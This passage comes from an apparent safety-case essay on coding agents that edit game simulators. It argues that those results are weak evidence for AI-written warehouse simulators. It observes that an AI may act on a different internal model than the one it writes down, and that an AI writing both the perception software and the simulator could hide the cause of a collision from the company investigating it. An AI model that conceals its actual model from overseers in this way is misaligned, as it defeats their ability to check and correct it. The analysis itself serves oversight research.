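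The way the edits failed is more worrying for a safety case than how often they failed. Of 320 failed attempts across the seven agents, 272 produced a game that built and loaded normally but behaved incorrectly. A warehouse simulator with the same kind of fault could use the wrong braking rate on wet floors and still show robots driving and workers walking, so nobody would notice the error unless they tested that case.

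Ku and colleagues also checked whether the agents had accidentally changed anything else. Between 96.9% and 100% of these regression checks passed, depending on the agent. But only 30 of the 110 tasks had such checks, and most of those tasks were simple property edits. We have much less evidence about system-level side effects, which are probably more common.

These experiments test whether the code does what someone asked. That is enough for a game, where the request defines what is correct. But for a warehouse simulator, someone first has to find out how much a wet floor weakens the brakes, and an agent that perfectly follows a wrong instruction will produce a wrong simulator. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well an AI could work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by itself.

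If the code is right, this approach comes closest to supplying all four capabilities, because the result is a designed simulator. Like any designed simulator, it still needs testing against the real warehouse. GPT-5.6 Sol typically took 16 to 19 minutes to make a system-level edit, but people will likely need much longer to check the result, especially if the AI rewrites large parts of the program.

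The program describes the world, even if the robot's own AI wrote it. An AI can act on a different model from the one it writes down. In the Freeciv experiments, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the effects of changes better when it wrote and ran its own simulator than when it answered directly. A company that wants to know why its robot drove into aisle 7 would still need a read-out or tests of the robot's behaviour.

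The fault could even go unnoticed if the same AI controls the robot and writes the software that turns the ceiling camera's images into the simulator's starting state. The AI and its software might both mistake a kneeling worker for a box. The simulator and the read-out would then both show no worker in the aisle, and the company would lose the discrepancy that pointed to the cause of the collision.
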